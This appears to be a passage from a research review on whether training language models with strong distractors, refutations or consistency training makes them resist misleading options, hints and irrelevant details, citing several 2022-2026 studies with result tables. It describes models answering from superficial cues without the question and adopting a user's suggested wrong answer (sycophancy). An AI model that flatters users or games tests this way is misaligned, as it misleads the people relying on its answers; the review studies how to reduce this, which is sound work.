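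Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, combine both effects in a formula for the chance that a model picks the right option despite faulty reasoning:

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the faulty reasoning still favours the right option. With invented values of λ = 0.4, s = 0.6 and n = 4, the chance of picking the right option is 46%. Adding six options without changing s lowers it only to 40%. Keeping four options but including a tempting distractor that cuts s to 0.2 lowers it to 22%.

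### Weak and strong distractors

To test this, Guo and colleagues took questions with ten options and kept only the right answer and one distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by sampling eight answers from a model and calculating what share of its wrong answers were that option. They then trained models by reinforcement learning on the two-option questions and tested them on 1,413 other questions with all ten options.

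| Distractors in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| One at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Weak distractors clearly made training worse. The models soon answered many of those questions correctly on every attempt, so the attempts all got the same score and the models learned nothing from them. But Llama answered only about 11 more test questions correctly after training with the strongest distractor than with a random one, and Qwen only about 5 more, which could easily be chance. The last row also has an advantage, because models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options.

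The researchers also developed a way to strengthen the wrong options in existing medical questions. A language model proposes new distractors, and the model being trained answers the question several times. The method keeps a distractor if the model picks it at least once. Once every slot has such a distractor, each further round tries to replace the weakest with a stronger one. A separate check rejects proposals that mean the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is vitamin B1. The table gives average accuracy on five medical tests.

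| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Same questions without options | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Strengthened options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper's main reported gains, about 3.2 points, compare the last row with the first. The gains over training on the original options are 1.7 and 2.5 points. The researchers repeated the training three times, but the results they label as training on the original options almost exactly match the untrained models' results on every test. The label is probably wrong. If so, the repeats confirm only the gain over no training.

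In the paper's worked example, a man becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack, and the oxygen level in his pulmonary artery has risen. The correct option is a harsh murmur at the lower left of the breastbone. The model that wrote the distractors attributed this murmur to a leaking mitral valve, but the rise in oxygen points to a hole between the heart's lower chambers. Training used only the options, so the false explanation did no harm, but it would have if someone had reused it in a refutation. The example also doesn't show that the new options are harder, because the paper prints the same three distractors before and after its procedure.

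This method penalises tempting answers without explaining why they are wrong. Students who meet plausible wrong options sometimes recall them later as true, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether their models showed a similar effect. They also report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the trained models, when wrong, chose the most tempting option less often.

### Choosing an option without the question

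Avoiding a distractor may also be a test-taking skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three tests. Every model beat random guessing. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of the school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that some used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. On a question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right option.

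Other strategies required real knowledge. A model rejected one option because spiders eat insects, not grass, which is a sound refutation whatever the question is. Models also tried to reconstruct the question. In the science examples where they did this, the reconstruction matched the original question in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. The models may have seen some of the questions during training, although none of the reconstructions used the exact original wording.

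A high score without the question therefore doesn't prove that a model is using a trick, but it does mean researchers should also test refutation-trained models with the questions hidden. If training makes a model avoid distractors equally often with and without the question, the model has probably learned what wrong options look like, which would help little when a user asks an open question.

### Credit for ruling options out

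*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with six other scoring schemes on 31 models. In one scheme, the model lists the options it considers wrong. Its score is the share of the wrong options that it lists, or zero if it also lists the right answer. A second version gives 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong option listed, where n is the number of options, and subtracts a full point for listing the right answer.

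A model that can rule out two of four options but can't choose between the other two has an expected accuracy of 50%. Under either elimination scheme, it scores 2/3 if it stops after eliminating those two. Eliminating a third option at random would lower its expected score to 1/2 under the first scheme and 1/3 under the second, so both schemes reward it for stopping when it can't distinguish the remaining options.

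Under the first scheme, a model that eliminates two options at random keeps the right answer half the time and scores 1/3 on average, more than the 1/4 it would get by guessing an answer. The second scheme removes this advantage, since each random elimination scores (3/4 × 1/3) − (1/4 × 1) = 0 on average.

Both elimination schemes changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Schemes that penalised wrong answers or asked for a confidence level ranked the models much as accuracy did. Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options, which lowered their elimination scores even on questions they would have answered correctly. Smaller models and those without extended reasoning were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by eliminating an option they had chosen under ordinary scoring.

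The change in ranking shows that elimination scores measure something different from accuracy, but part of the difference may arise because models generally have trouble finding wrong answers. The scores also don't measure well whether a model resists tempting wrong answers. A model that rules out $40 and $200 but keeps both 5 and 10 cents gets two thirds of the points, although it has not rejected the only tempting wrong answer. A better measure would count how often the model eliminates the most tempting wrong answer while keeping the right one.

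### An early test of refutations

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, came closest to testing whether refutations protect a model from misleading patterns. They trained small models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give an answer and then a rationale, and tested them partly on hard questions, where a pattern from the training data points to the wrong answer. In the commonsense data, for example, the word "fountain" appears unusually often in right options, so a question with "fountain" in a wrong option counts as hard.

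When models judged how two sentences relate, rationales often made them more resistant to such patterns if there was little training data, and less resistant if there was a lot. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed.

The researchers then compared the parts of the ECQA explanations, using 1,000 training questions. They trained the models on each question both with and without its rationale. The table shows the change in BART-large's accuracy compared with training on answers only. The figures after ± are standard errors.

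| Rationale in training | All test questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Why the right option is right | +2.2 ± 1.3 points | +2.2 ± 1.0 points |
| Why the other options are wrong | −4.1 ± 1.2 points | −3.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Both, combined in one text | −2.3 ± 1.1 points | −1.7 ± 1.2 points |

Three other models showed a similar pattern. This is direct evidence against training on refutations alone, at least in this form. The model answered fewer questions correctly, but the gap between easy and hard questions hardly changed, so the result doesn't show that refutations made the model rely more on misleading patterns.

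Length could explain some of the harm, since the refutations averaged 60 tokens and the explanations of the right option averaged 29. Ross and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting every text to at most 96 tokens, but a refutation of average length was already under that limit. Many of the refutations were also poor. For a question about where to get a dog, one rejects the park on the ground that dogs found there are street dogs. The model also wrote its rationale after the answer, so a refutation could not influence the answer it accompanied.

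### Training models to ignore a hint

More recent work trains models to resist misleading hints without explaining why the suggested answer is wrong. In *consistency training*, a model first answers a question without a hint, then learns to give the same response when a hint is added. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 this way on hints in which the user suggests an answer. The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a hint pointed to it than when there was no hint. The control model was trained on its own responses to questions without hints.

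| Hint | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests the answer (used in training) | 23 points | 16 | 3 |
| An earlier example contains the wrong answer | 36 points | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions the option | 14 points | 12 | 6 |
| The prompt argues for the wrong answer | 67 points | 72 | 59 |

Training nearly eliminated the effect of the hint it used and reduced the effect of eight other kinds of hint by an average of 37%. It did little to reduce the effect of an argument for a wrong answer. A model can ignore a bare suggestion, but it may copy the steps of an argument into its own reasoning. Refutations seem most likely to help with such arguments, because they show where the argument fails, but Chua and colleagues did not try them.

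Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. They compared it with direct preference optimisation, which also penalised the response the model gave when influenced by the user's wrong answer. Direct preference optimisation worked extremely well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but did worst of all the methods on Gemini.

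A model trained to ignore hints can also lose the benefit of correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the training on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On questions the models got wrong without a hint, training reduced the influence of hints towards the right answer about as much as hints towards another wrong answer. The effect of training also depended on the hint's position. Hints had always come before the question in training, and when the researchers moved them to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of their influence.

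The hint named a wrong option in 80% of Gupta and colleagues' training questions, so ignoring it was usually the right policy. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made hints right exactly half the time, so a model gained nothing by always following or always opposing them. It used reinforcement learning with an extra penalty for following a wrong hint, and its training hints claimed that most people chose a certain answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading hints rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the model also improved on kinds of hint it had not seen in training.

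Some of this improvement may come from the model answering better in general. On 246 validation questions, accuracy without a hint rose from 66.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy with a false claim about the majority rose only from 63.3% to 68.7%. The hint lowered accuracy by 3 points before training and 12 points afterwards. The drop from one new kind of hint, an irrelevant remark, did shrink, from 20 points to 7. Every question had only two options, so any wrong answer after a misleading hint counted as following the hint, even if the model didn't know the answer.

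### Irrelevant details and familiar puzzles

Irrelevant details in a question can mislead a model without suggesting an answer, as when a bat-and-ball problem mentions that a glove costs $3. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that such details lowered one small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length still lost 14 to 20 points, while writing about five times as much text as standard models. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model paid more attention to irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention could be a cause of the errors or a sign that the model was already failing to solve the problem.

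The best current models rarely fail simple questions on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but on average they had an estimated 85.8% chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

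This second measure is strict. If a model gets five of its six sampled answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is only 5/15, or one in three. If errors were spread at random across questions, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because a few questions account for many of the errors.

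Most of the errors have little to do with traps. About 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading an image. Another 8%, or less than 1% of all answers, came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle when a detail had changed, or from accepting a false premise. These shares are approximate because another language model classified the errors. Written refutations seem unlikely to help much with the visual errors, since Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning greatly improved results on text and symbols but barely affected those on images.

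Training on refutations could even cause errors on altered puzzles. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball. The ball now costs 10 cents. A model trained on many explanations of why "10 cents" is wrong might reject it and answer 5 cents. The original question would not reveal this problem, because 5 cents is the correct answer there.

### Traps unlike those in training

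Refutation training has not yet been tested on unfamiliar kinds of trap. If a model trains on refutations of arithmetic mistakes, like the subtraction error in the bat-and-ball problem, the test should include traps that work differently, such as false premises, persuasive arguments for wrong answers and irrelevant details. Solving the same puzzle with new numbers would show only that the model had learned one check.

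The training could use the matched passages described earlier. Some test questions should have a tempting answer that is correct, to detect models that have learned to reject anything that looks like a trap. Others should have no options, so that the model has to produce the right answer and can't find it by elimination.
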